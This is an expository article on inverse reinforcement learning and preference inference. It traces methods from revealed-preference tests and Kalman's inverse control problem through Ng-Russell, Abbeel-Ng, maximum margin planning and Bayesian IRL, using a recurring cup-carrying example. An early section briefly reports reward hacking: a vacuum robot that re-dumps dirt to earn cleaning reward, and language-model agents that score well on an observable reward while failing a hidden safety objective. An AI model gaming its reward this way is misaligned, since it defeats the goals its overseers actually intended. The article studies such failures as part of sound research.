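# Inferring a person's intended objective with inverse reinforcement learning and preference inference

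## What it means to infer an objective from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. Preference inference is a looser name for the same project, and it also covers other evidence, such as comparisons and corrections. Both try to infer an *objective*, a function that scores states, actions or outcomes by how much a person wants them. Some researchers write it as a reward, where more is better, and others as a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. The *intended objective* is the one the person has in mind. A machine cannot observe it directly and has to estimate it from evidence.

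In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and a computer finds, by trial and error, behaviour that scores well on it. Inverse reinforcement learning is so named because it reverses this older problem, starting from the behaviour and looking for the reward function.

### Why not just write it down?

A programmer can sometimes write down the reward directly. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives chess as the easy case, with a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. A program trained on that reward can outplay the best humans after enough games against itself. Nobody has an equally short formula for the reward in cleaning a table or scrambling an egg.

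Driving illustrates how hard it can be to specify the objective of even a familiar task. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) list some of what a driver trades off on a highway, including following distance, distance from the curb and pedestrians, speed, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. A reward function needs an exact weight for each. Both could drive competently, but neither believed he could confidently write down those weights. The objective may be easy to state in English (they suggest "personal happiness"), but an algorithm needs it as a function of the car's state. They report that, in practice, engineers adjusted the reward by hand until the behaviour looked right.

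Rewards that look reasonable can also be wrong. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, retell a textbook example in which a vacuum robot earns reward for each act of cleaning up dirt. Its best course is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again. Specialists make similar mistakes. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, ran eight simple sanity checks on published reward functions for self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them. The problem remains in more capable systems. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that frontier language models, with no training on the task, score high on the reward they can observe while doing poorly on a hidden safety objective.

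Inference avoids some of this because people can often do, or recognise, what they cannot specify. The application that Rawat and Rust believe is the largest published used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a route-preference function with 360 million parameters. Travellers had shown by driving how they weighed traffic against distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved a global measure of route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

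### The decision problem behind the behaviour

An action is evidence about a person's wishes only in combination with some account of the situation. The standard account is the Markov decision process, which has five ingredients:

- a set of states, S, the situations the person can be in;
- a set of actions, A;
- transition probabilities, T(s, a, s′), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
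- a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards that arrive later;
- a reward function, R(s, a), the score for taking action a in state s.

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.35 today. (Economists often write the discount factor as β. Here β is reserved for something else.)

A *policy*, π, is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The value of a policy from state s is the total discounted reward a person can expect by following it:

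V^π(s) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

The Q-value does the same job for a single action. It is the expected total from taking action a now and following the policy afterwards:

Q^π(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V^π(s′), summed over the possible next states s′.

Q-values matter because people choose actions for their consequences. When a driver turns into a slow side street to avoid a traffic jam, the turn may have a poor immediate reward but the highest Q-value of the available actions. It doesn't show that the driver likes side streets. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the programmer fixes R and the computer searches for the policy with the highest value. In the inverse problem, the analyst typically has some record of the person's behaviour and everything in the list except R.

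### The four parts of every method

Methods for inferring an objective differ widely in detail, but each needs human data, a hypothesis space, a behavioural model and an inference rule.

The human data may be *demonstrations*, which are recorded examples of a person performing the task, but it can also take many other forms. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that many kinds of feedback can be treated as a person choosing one option from a set. When a person compares two robot motions, the set is known and has two members. When a person demonstrates a task, the set contains every motion they could have made, and the designer has to guess its extent. A person who hits the off switch has chosen the robot's motion so far, followed by standing still, over whatever it was about to do next. The framework even covers a row of shoes lined up by the door, since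 somebody made the effort to line them up. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that when the set is implicit, a designer who guesses it wrongly may draw the wrong conclusion from the choice.

The *hypothesis space* is the set of candidate objectives that the method is able to consider. It might be a short list, or every setting of a neural network's parameters. A common choice builds each candidate from *features*, measurable aspects of behaviour such as speed or height above a table, and takes a weighted sum:

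R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s), or w · φ(s) for short.

Each φ is a feature and each w is the weight the person puts on it. In Abbeel and Ng's driving work, one feature might record whether the car has just hit another car and a second whether it is in the middle lane. To score a whole journey, one adds up each feature along the way and applies the same weights. The linear form makes the search much easier, because one has to find only k numbers instead of an unknown function. However, anything without its own feature can affect the score only to the extent that the listed features correlate with it.

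The *behavioural model* links the objective to what the person does. The simplest version is that people always take the best option. That is brittle, since a single slip by the person would rule out the true objective for good. Most of the methods in later sections therefore use a softer rule, *Boltzmann rationality*, in which better options are more likely but no option is impossible:

P(option) = exp(β × value of the option) / sum of exp(β × value) over all the options.

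If the objective is a cost, a minus sign goes in front of β. The number β is the *rationality coefficient*. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, so choices carry no information about what the person wants. As β grows very large, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1, and the person is modelled as a perfect optimiser. If one of two options is better by a single unit of value, the person picks it 50 percent of the time at β = 0, about 73 percent at β = 1 and over 99 percent at β = 5. A bigger gap in value makes a mistake rarer, so small mistakes are much more likely under the model than large ones.

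Authors differ on what they use as "value" in the formula. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the formula to single actions and use Q-values. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, apply it to whole motions and use total cost. They also point out that doubling every weight and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so comparing values of β means little until the scale of the weights is fixed.

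The last part, the *inference rule*, turns the data into a conclusion about the candidates. Some rules return the single candidate that fits best, while others return a *posterior*, which is the probability of each candidate given the data.

### A cup and three paths

A small example will recur throughout. It is a stripped-down relative of one in Bobu and colleagues, where a robot arm learns to bring a cup down to a kitchen table and has no feature for distance from the person's body. The numbers here are invented. A robot watches a person choose among three paths for carrying a cup, and each path has three costs:

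| | Height above the table | Time near the laptop | Closeness to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Path 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Path 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The robot's hypothesis space contains two possible objectives for the person, minimising height and minimising time near the laptop. But the person cares only about closeness, so they always pick path 3.

A person who minimised height would take path 1, and a person who minimised time near the laptop would take path 2. Neither would take path 3. Letting the robot consider weighted mixtures of the two objectives would not help, because path 2 is as good as path 3 on height and spends less time near the laptop. The third column explains the choice of path 3, but the robot does not have that information.

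### Which candidate, and whether any

Deciding which candidate is correct is a different task from deciding whether any of them is. Methods for the first task take the hypothesis space as given and rank the candidates in it. One candidate will rank highest, or several will tie, however badly they all fit. This is true even of a posterior, because its probabilities must add up to one across the candidates. For the second task, a method has to compare all the candidates with the behaviour and be able to reject them all. Bobu and colleagues put the distinction in these terms, and argue that even methods that carefully track their uncertainty address only the first task. In the cup example, neither height nor laptop is the right answer, so the useful question is whether either one accounts for a person who keeps choosing path 3.

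*Realizability* is the assumption that the hypothesis space contains the intended objective. When it fails, the hypothesis space is misspecified. *Misspecification* is the general term for a mismatch between a method's assumptions and the truth. In the cup example, only the hypothesis space is misspecified. The person is perfectly consistent and makes no errors, so a behavioural model with a large β describes them well.

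The behavioural model can fail even when the list is complete. Ramachandran and Amir explicitly assume that the expert tries to maximise total reward, does not experiment, and follows a fixed policy. A beginner violates at least the last of these assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that earlier work assumed a fixed policy even when it modelled humans as uncertain or error-prone.

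The behavioural model can also fail because people have limited attention. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) considers drivers who steer among cones, parked cars and patches of ice. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes the driver has an accurate and complete picture of the road. To see how well it could handle drivers who did not, the researchers let it add an invented bonus for driving over ice to the true reward. They worried that some sensible-looking reward may always fit the behaviour well enough. The method could then infer that a driver likes ice when the driver had simply failed to notice it.

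So a failed assumption does not usually stop the calculation, and it can go unnoticed. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when people do not choose in the way the model assumes, the fitted reward is still well defined but need not be the person's own. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) warns that a misspecified parametric model can bias the reward estimates and invalidate predictions about changed circumstances. The two failures can also produce the same observed choice. A person who takes path 3 once might want something the robot has no feature for, or might have meant to take path 2 and been careless.

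### Learning to imitate and learning what someone wants

How much this matters depends on what the inferred objective is for. Ng and Russell (2000) named two uses in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*: acquiring a skill from an expert, and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. Ramachandran and Amir call the corresponding tasks apprenticeship learning and reward learning. They judge apprenticeship learning by whether the learned policy gets nearly as much reward as the best policy would, and reward learning by whether the estimate is close to the true reward.

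A robot can imitate an expert without inferring a reward, by copying the expert's action in each state, which is called behaviour cloning. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches for a robot that has to cross a city quickly. A robot that copies the expert learns to turn right at a particular intersection, and may fail at one the expert never visited. A robot that infers a reward can learn that the expert prefers fast roads with few stop signs, and apply that preference on streets that were not in the demonstrations.

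Even when a method infers a reward, the reward may be only a means of matching the expert's performance. Abbeel and Ng prove that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's own reward function, but they say it may never recover that function. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes their "reward function" as a classifier that distinguishes the expert's behaviour from the learner's attempts, which seems fair.

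Reward learning has no such latitude, because somebody intends to use the inferred objective. For example, Rawat and Rust describe a study that inferred Danish car buyers' preferences under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, then used them to predict the effects of tax rates with little precedent in Danish data. A household robot also uses the preferences it infers, but they belong to somebody else. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that a person's behaviour in the morning may reveal a desire for coffee. The robot should learn that the person wants coffee, without acquiring a goal of getting coffee for itself.

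The cup example shows how much the two aims can differ. Suppose the robot doesn't try to explain the person's choice and only looks for a path with the same height and the same time near the laptop. Only path 3 has a height of 3 and a laptop time of 2, so the robot imitates the person perfectly, even though its model doesn't include closeness to the person. If the person then moves to the other side of the table, the robot will still match height and laptop time, and may carry the cup right past them.

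## From utility theory to the first algorithms, 1938 to 2006

Economists and control engineers worked on inverse problems decades before anyone used the name inverse reinforcement learning. Some of them first asked whether any objective of a given kind could explain the observed behaviour, a question that later methods tended to skip.

### Testing purchases for consistency

Economists call a person's objective a utility function. The classic argument that people might have one comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved in the second edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1947) that anyone whose preferences among gambles obey a few axioms chooses as if to maximise the expected value of some utility function. One axiom rules out circular preferences, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea. The theorem does not establish whether a particular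 person obeys the axioms.

Paul Samuelson had supplied the beginnings of a test in 1938, using only prices and purchases. If a shopper buys basket A when she could have afforded basket B, she reveals a preference for A. A consistent shopper will not then buy B on a day when A is within her budget. Here is an invented shopper who fails:

| | Price of coffee | Price of tea | Basket bought | Amount spent | Cost of the other week's basket |
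|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 coffee, 1 tea | 9 | 6 |
| Week 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 coffee, 4 tea | 9 | 6 |

Each week she could have bought the other basket and had 3 left over. Her purchase in week 1 therefore implies that she strictly prefers the coffee-heavy basket, and her purchase in week 2 implies the opposite. No utility function in which more is better is consistent with both purchases.

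Sydney Afriat extended the idea to any number of purchases in 1967. Give each purchase i a utility number Uᵢ and a positive number λᵢ, which stands for how much an extra unit of money was worth to the shopper at the time. Afriat proved that a utility function in which more is better fits the data exactly when some choice of these numbers satisfies, for every pair of purchases i and j,

Uⱼ ≤ Uᵢ + λᵢ × (cost of basket j at the prices of purchase i − amount spent on purchase i).

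For the shopper above, this gives U₂ ≤ U₁ − 3λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ − 3λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive. In 1982, Hal Varian showed how to run an equivalent test on real data by checking chains of revealed preferences for contradictions.

If λ did not have to be positive, any set of purchases would pass, because one could set every λ to zero and every U to the same number. That solution describes a shopper who is indifferent between all baskets. A very similar solution appears again in inverse reinforcement learning.

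Passing the test can also be weak evidence that the shopper's preferences are consistent. Suppose she had bought the tea-heavy basket in week 1 and the coffee-heavy one in week 2, spending 6 each time when the other basket would have cost 9. These purchases don't show which basket she prefers, so she passes without having had any chance to fail. If she does fail, the test doesn't show why. She may be inconsistent, her tastes may have changed, or she may have had guests in week 2 who only drink tea.

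The same reasoning applies to the cup example. If neither weight can be negative, path 3 is consistent with a mixture of height and laptop time only if both weights are zero. The person would then be indifferent between all paths, so a test like Afriat's would reject the robot's hypothesis space after one observation.

### Kalman's inverse problem

Rudolf Kalman asked the corresponding question about machines in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964). Control engineers already knew how to compute the best feedback rule for a given quadratic cost. Kalman worked in the other direction, asking which feedback rules are optimal for some quadratic cost.

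A simple case is a person trying to keep a broom upright. Let x be the broom's lean and u the correcting push, and suppose the lean changes at the rate x + u, so an uncorrected broom falls faster and faster. The feedback rule is u = −kx, a push proportional to the lean, and any k above 1 keeps the broom up. Each candidate cost is the total over time of qx² + u², where q ≥ 0 measures how much the person minds the lean compared with the effort.

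Solving the ordinary control problem shows that k is optimal when q = k² − 2k. Someone who uses k = 3 is therefore behaving optimally for q = 3. For k = 1.5 to be optimal, q would have to be −0.75, which would reward letting the broom lean. The rule k = 1.5 therefore keeps the broom upright but is not optimal for any of the candidate costs.

Kalman's general condition covers systems with a single control input and any number of state variables. The state changes at the rate Fx + gu, where the matrix F describes how the system moves by itself and the vector g how the control affects it, and the rule is u = −k · x. Provided the control can steer every part of the state, the rule is optimal for some quadratic cost if and only if it is stabilising and

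|1 + k · (iωI − F)⁻¹g| ≥ 1 for every frequency ω.

Engineers call the expression between the bars the return difference. It is the difference between a signal injected at the control input and the signal that comes back around the feedback loop. The condition means that feedback must never amplify a disturbance at that point, whatever its frequency. For the broom, the condition reduces to k ≥ 2, which agrees with the formula for q.

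Kalman fixed the weight on u² at 1, so his candidate objectives, like Afriat's, exclude total indifference. Many workable rules fail the test because his hypothesis space is also small.

### Harold Zurcher's buses

Both tests are all-or-nothing, and data about people are usually noisy. John Rust dealt with this problem in a 1987 study of Harold Zurcher, who managed maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month Zurcher decided whether to replace a bus's engine. Waiting meant higher running costs and a greater chance of a breakdown, but replacement was expensive. Rust had monthly records of mileage and engine replacements, and wanted to infer how Zurcher weighed the two costs.

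Rawat and Rust explain that in a standard Markov decision process the optimal policy generally picks one action in each state, so if two buses had the same mileage and Zurcher replaced only one engine, the model would give the data a probability of zero. The solution is to assume that the person also sees things the analyst does not, and to represent them by adding a term to each action's reward, a "shock", that is random to everybody else. In this model, Zurcher always makes the best choice given what he knows, but his choices look partly random in the records.

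If the shocks are independent across actions and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the recorded choices follow the Boltzmann rule exactly. The values in the rule are Q-values, which here include the benefit of being able to respond to future shocks, and β is 1 divided by the scale of the shocks. Rust estimated the costs with two nested loops. The inner loop solved Zurcher's planning problem for a trial set of costs, and the outer loop adjusted the costs to make the observed decisions as probable as possible.

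Economists call models of this type dynamic discrete choice. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that, when the scales match, these models make the same predictions as a version of inverse reinforcement learning in which the person gets a bonus for acting unpredictably. So no one can tell from records of states and actions, however many there are, whether the person is a perfect optimiser with private information or has a taste for randomness.

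The shocks can account for features missing from the model, but only if they meet Rust's assumption that, once the mileage is known, one month's shock carries no information about the next month's. An engine that had sounded rough since spring would violate this assumption. The example of the person with the cup would too, because closeness favours path 3 on every trip.

### The inequality a reward has to satisfy

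In a three-page conference abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, Russell (1998) posed the problem for machine learning as finding the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time and, if available, a model of its environment. He knew of the economists' work, and his reference list includes a paper in which Rust asked whether people behave as dynamic programming prescribes. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that Russell also saw that the problem is ill-posed, because even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine a unique reward function.

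Ng and Russell's first algorithms followed in 2000. The simplest case has finitely many states and a reward that depends only on the state, and the analyst knows the transition probabilities and the person's whole policy. We can relabel the actions so that the person chooses action 1 in every state. P₁ is the table of transition probabilities under action 1, with one row for each current state and one column for each next state, and Pₐ is the same table for another action a.

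The value of the person's policy is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever action 1 leads:

V = R + γP₁V, which rearranges to V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R.

The policy is optimal exactly when no single change of action would improve on it. So in every state, R + γP₁V must be at least as large as R + γPₐV. The R cancels, γ divides out, and substituting the formula for V leaves

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

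This is a list of linear inequalities in R, one for each state and alternative action. A reward explains the policy if and only if it satisfies all of them.

Setting R to zero everywhere gives 0 ≥ 0, so the all-zero reward always passes. Any other constant reward also passes, because under any constant reward every policy earns the same total and is therefore optimal. These rewards correspond to the shopper who is indifferent between all baskets, and Ng and Russell had no condition like Afriat's or Kalman's to exclude them.

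A subtler difficulty is that many rewards that are not constant can fit the same behavior. For example, a sentry with two posts, A and B, can stay put or cross over at each step. If the sentry walks to B and remains there, the inequalities reduce to R(B) ≥ R(A), which half of all possible reward functions satisfy.

### Choosing one reward by its margin

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* calls this degeneracy, and offers what it describes as natural heuristics for removing it. The main idea is to choose the reward that makes the observed policy look as much better than its alternatives as possible. In each state, take the gap between the left side of the inequality and zero for the closest competing action. Then solve this problem:

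- maximise the sum of these gaps over all states, minus λ times the sum of |R(s)|;
- require every inequality to hold;
- require |R(s)| ≤ R_max in every state.

Without the bound R_max, scaling up the reward could make the gaps as large as desired. The λ term penalises large rewards and tends to produce solutions that are zero in most states, which Ng and Russell considered simpler. After a standard rewriting, the problem is a linear programme, an optimisation whose objective and constraints are linear, so a computer can solve it quickly.

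For the sentry with R_max = 1, the rule maximises 2(R(B) − R(A)) − λ(|R(A)| + |R(B)|). If λ is below 2, the solution is R(B) = 1 and R(A) = −1. This solution is the same for a sentry who hates post A and one who finds B very slightly nicer, because R_max sets the sizes. If λ is above 2, the solution is the all-zero reward again. The margin rule is a sensible convention for picking one of many rewards, but I don't think its choice is evidence about which one the person has.

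Later methods still face this problem. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations and Feedback* (2024) avoids the all-zero reward by maximising the gap between the expert's expected reward and that of a deliberately poor policy, such as one that acts at random. *Offline Inverse RL* describes a line of work since 2021 that computes the whole set of compatible rewards instead of choosing one.

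### When no reward fits

The inequalities can also rule out every reward function except the constant ones. Suppose the sentry paces back and forth between A and B forever. Leaving A is optimal only if B is at least as valuable, and leaving B is optimal only if A is at least as valuable. The two values must therefore be equal, which requires R(A) = R(B).

Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a geometric account of such cases. Each inequality corresponds to an arrow from the origin, and a reward explains the policy if all the arrows lie on one side of a flat surface through the origin. When the arrows surround the origin, no such surface exists. They say that no non-zero reward works in this case, but constant rewards always work, so "no non-constant reward" is a safer reading. They also identify a borderline case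 in which tiny errors in the estimated transition probabilities can change the answer, and no finite amount of data can guarantee a correct one.

This test resembles those of Afriat and Kalman, but it depends heavily on restricting rewards to states. If the reward can also depend on the action, a reward of 1 for crossing over and 0 for staying explains the sentry's pacing. More generally, any fixed rule of behaviour is optimal under a reward of 1 for the action it chooses in each state and 0 for any other action, so no such rule can fail the test.

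Ng and Russell met the opposite problem when they moved to infinite state spaces and built rewards from weighted features. There may be no weighted sum, except a trivial one, that makes the observed policy optimal. They replaced the strict inequalities with a penalty that counts a violation twice as much as an equally large success. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, describes the penalty as a provision for the case where optimality isn't feasible. This fix is practical, but it makes the calculation return a reward even when no candidate fits the observed policy.

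In the cup example, the failure can stay hidden in a different way. If each weight can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, as Ng and Russell allowed for features, the robot can consider people who like height or like being near the laptop. The margin rule then assigns a cost of −1 to both. Path 3, which the person chose, is the clear winner, with a total cost of −5 against −3 for each of the other two paths. The robot would conclude that the person enjoys carrying the cup high and next to the laptop. A designer who had ruled out negative costs would have seen that no weights fitted the person's choice.

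### Matching the expert's features

Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm largely avoids the question of which reward is correct. They assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, R*(s) = w* · φ(s), and defined the *feature expectations* of a policy as the discounted total of each feature that it accumulates on average:

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ].

If one feature is 1 whenever a car is in the middle lane, and γ is 0.9, a car that never leaves that lane has a feature expectation of 10. The weights don't change over time, so they factor out of the sum, and the value of a policy is w* · μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same value, whatever w* is.

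The Abbeel and Ng algorithm looks for a policy that matches the expert's feature expectations, μ_E:

1. Estimate μ_E by averaging over the demonstrations. Pick any policy to start the collection, and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy in the collection by the largest possible margin, t.
3. If t is no more than a small tolerance ε, stop.
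4. Otherwise, use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the reward w · φ. Add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

The algorithm takes two rounds of learning when the available policies are the three cup paths and the features are height and laptop time. A positive weight here means the person likes that feature. The collection starts with path 1.

| Round | Weight on height | Weight on laptop time | Margin t | Best path under these weights |
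|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | −0.32 | 3.16 | Path 2 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 | Path 3 |

Path 3 matches the person exactly, so the margin falls to zero and the algorithm stops. Again, the last weights it used describe someone who likes both height and the laptop.

The algorithm generally ends with a collection of policies, none of which necessarily matches the expert on its own. The designer can inspect them and pick one, or the machine can choose one at random at the start of each run, with the probabilities set so that the average comes as close as possible to μ_E.

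The proof that a match is good enough takes three lines. Let π be a policy whose feature expectations are within ε of the expert's. Then

|value of π − value of the expert| = |w* · μ(π) − w* · μ_E|

≤ ‖w*‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖

≤ ε.

The second line is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the third uses the assumption that w* has length at most 1. The argument doesn't require knowing w*, so the guarantee holds for every reward that is a linear combination of the features with a weight vector of length at most 1. It also doesn't require the expert to be optimal, so if the expert drives badly, the imitator will drive equally badly.

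Realizability enters in the first line. Value equals w* · μ only if the true reward is exactly a weighted sum of the listed features. Suppose instead that R*(s) = w* · φ(s) + δ(s), where δ is the part that the features miss. Abbeel and Ng state that the loss then grows at most in proportion to the largest value of |δ|, which they call graceful degradation. The constant is easy to work out. Over a whole run, δ can add or subtract at most max|δ|/(1 − γ) for each policy, so the gap between the two policies is at most

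ε + 2 max|δ|/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and rewards no larger than 1, the highest possible value is 100. If the missing part of the reward is at most δ = 0.01 per step, the loss in value is at most 2, which is small. But if the missing feature accounts for most of what the person cares about, δ is about as large as the reward and the bound guarantees nothing.

The algorithm does not detect when a feature is missing from the list. Abbeel and Ng prove that it stops after a limited number of rounds for any set of features, since the expert's own behaviour shows that a match is possible. A small final margin therefore shows that the machine has matched the expert on the listed features, but not that the list is complete.

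Their experiments don't test that either. In one, an agent moved around a grid of 128 by 128 cells divided into 64 regions, and the true reward was a weighted sum of 64 features, one for each region, so realizability held by construction. The method approached the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations, far fewer than direct imitation needed. (The theory is much more pessimistic. To be 95 percent sure of coming within 1 percent of the maximum possible value, their formula asks for about 10 million demonstrations.)

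The other experiment used a driving simulator. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nasty" style that meant hitting as many cars as possible. Judging by eye, the algorithm learned to imitate all five; there was no true reward to score it against. Most of the learned reward weights made sense. Collisions got a weight of −0.08 for the nice driver and +0.23 for the nasty one. The nasty imitator spent slightly more of its time in collisions than its teacher had. The driver who stuck to the middle lane and ignored other cars got a collision weight of +0.01, which is close to indifference.

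### Maximum margin planning

Nathan Ratliff, Andrew Bagnell and Martin Zinkevich wanted a single cost function that a robot could use to plan routes on new terrain. Their *Maximum Margin Planning* (2006) takes a set of maps, each with a route that an expert has drawn on it, and looks for one set of weights that makes all the expert's routes cheap. In simplified form, the problem is to minimise

½‖w‖² + C × (ξ₁ + ξ₂ + … )

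subject to a constraint for every map i and every possible route p on it:

cost of the expert's route ≤ cost of p − L(p) + ξᵢ.

L(p) measures how much p differs from the expert's route, for instance by counting the cells that p visits and the expert did not. The more a route differs from the expert's, the more its cost has to exceed the expert's. This requirement deals with the all-zero solution, because if all the weights are zero, every route costs the same, and the constraints fail unless the ξs make up the difference.

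Each ξᵢ is a *slack variable*, the amount by which the expert's route on map i falls short of the required margin. The number C sets how heavily shortfalls count. Slack lets the method tolerate mistakes by an expert, disagreements between experts, errors in the map, and features that the designer left out.

Suppose a person carries the cup ten times and always takes path 3, and let L be 1 for the other two paths. If costs cannot be negative, no weights do better than zero on both features, which leaves a slack of 1 on every trip. Suppose a second person wants to avoid the laptop but is careless, and takes path 2 nine times and path 3 once. With C large, the method puts a weight of 0.5 on laptop time, which leaves no slack on nine trips and a slack of 2 on the other. Someone could tell these two people apart by looking at the slack on each trip, but the optimisation uses only the sum of the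 slacks.

Allowing negative costs removes even that clue, since a weight of −0.5 on both features explains all ten trips along path 3 with no slack. The method also takes a lot of computation. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* points out that *Maximum Margin Planning* and Abbeel and Ng's algorithm both solve the entire planning problem again each time they adjust the weights. Maximum entropy methods, which succeeded the margin methods from 2008, kept the features but replaced the margin with a probability for every route.

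## Probability distributions over objectives, 2007 to 2012

The margin methods return one reward function, even when many others would explain the behaviour equally well. Ramachandran and Amir illustrated the problem with an expert whose policy keeps leading back to three different states, so a high reward at any of them would explain the policy. They proposed keeping every candidate and giving each a probability, an approach they called Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. In the same year, cognitive scientists at MIT published a very similar calculation as a theory of how people work out each other's goals.

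### A posterior over rewards

The calculation starts from a *prior*, the probability of each reward function before the machine has seen any behaviour. It then needs a *likelihood*, the probability of the observed behaviour if a given reward function were the true one. Ramachandran and Amir get the likelihood of a single action from the Boltzmann rule:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q\*(s, a, R)) / Σ exp(β Q\*(s, a′, R)), where the sum is over all actions a′ available in state s.

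Q\* is the Q-value under the best policy for R. The modelled person may therefore slip now, but evaluates each action as if they will never slip again. The designer sets β according to how much they trust the expert (later methods infer it together with the objective). Since the expert's policy is fixed by assumption, the probabilities of the separate actions multiply to give P(D | R), the likelihood of the whole record D. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

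P(R | D) = P(D | R) P(R) / P(D).

The sum over actions depends on the reward function R, so it has to stay in the formula, while P(D), the total probability of the data over all reward functions, is the same for every R and cannot affect which one is more probable. Ramachandran and Amir fold both into a single constant, which their convergence proof drops. Taken literally, their formula favours reward functions with high rewards everywhere, because adding the same amount to every reward raises every Q-value. Choi and Kim avoid this problem in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by writing out the sum over actions in full.

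A designer can put background knowledge into the prior. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when the designer knows only the largest possible reward. If most states probably have negligible rewards, they suggest a Gaussian or Laplace prior, both of which peak at zero. For problems with a few valuable goal states, they suggest a Beta prior, which favours values near the two ends of the range. They also prove that Ng and Russell's algorithm is a special case of their method, because it returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known.

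### The PolicyWalk sampler

With a separate reward for each of 1,000 states, the posterior is a function of 1,000 variables, and nobody can write down its average directly. Ramachandran and Amir estimate it with a random walk, which visits reward functions in proportion to their posterior probability. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, works on a grid of possible reward functions:

1. Pick a random reward function R from the grid and compute its best policy, π.
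2. Pick one of R's neighbours on the grid at random, and call it R′.
3. Compute the Q-values of π under R′. If some action now beats the one that π chooses, update π. A few steps of ordinary planning are usually enough, because a small change in the reward usually changes the best policy only slightly.
4. Divide the posterior probability of R′ by that of R. If the ratio is 1 or more, move to R′. Otherwise, move with probability equal to the ratio, and stay at R if the move fails.
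5. Go back to step 2. After many rounds, average the reward functions visited.

Step 4 needs only a ratio, so P(D) cancels. This is convenient, because P(D) is hard to compute.

For a uniform prior, they prove that the number of steps needed grows roughly as the square of the number of states. The proof requires the largest possible reward to shrink as the number of states grows. They say this is hardly a restriction, since the rewards can be scaled back up afterwards without changing the best policy. But shrinking the rewards without raising β makes the modelled expert more random, so the proof covers an easier problem than it might seem.

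In their main experiments, Ramachandran and Amir generated random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states and drew the true rewards from a Gaussian distribution. One simulated expert learned by trial and error and stopped a little short of the best policy, and another planned only a limited number of steps ahead. PolicyWalk's estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm, and the resulting policies lost less value. Another experiment used adventure games in which an agent explores a dungeon for treasure. Neighbouring states in these games often have similar rewards. For example, whether a door is locked no longer matters once the agent has the treasure. A prior that encoded this similarity did significantly better than the generic priors.

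Neither simulated expert follows the Boltzmann rule exactly, so the results are some evidence that the method tolerates errors in the behavioural model. They do not show how the method performs when its hypothesis space leaves out the true reward, because it had a separate adjustable reward for every state and could represent practically any reward the experimenters might have drawn.

PolicyWalk is slow because it has to keep the optimal Q-values up to date. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a sampler that needs much less computation at each step and handles continuous state spaces. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces sampling with an approximation to the posterior that can be optimised directly. Both methods still compute a posterior over rewards from a prior and a likelihood.

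### Acting on the average reward

A machine with a posterior over reward functions still has to choose a policy. Ramachandran and Amir prove that it can minimise its expected loss by averaging the reward functions, weighting each by its posterior probability, and following the best policy for that average. This avoids what looks like a difficult search for a policy that minimises expected loss across all the candidates.

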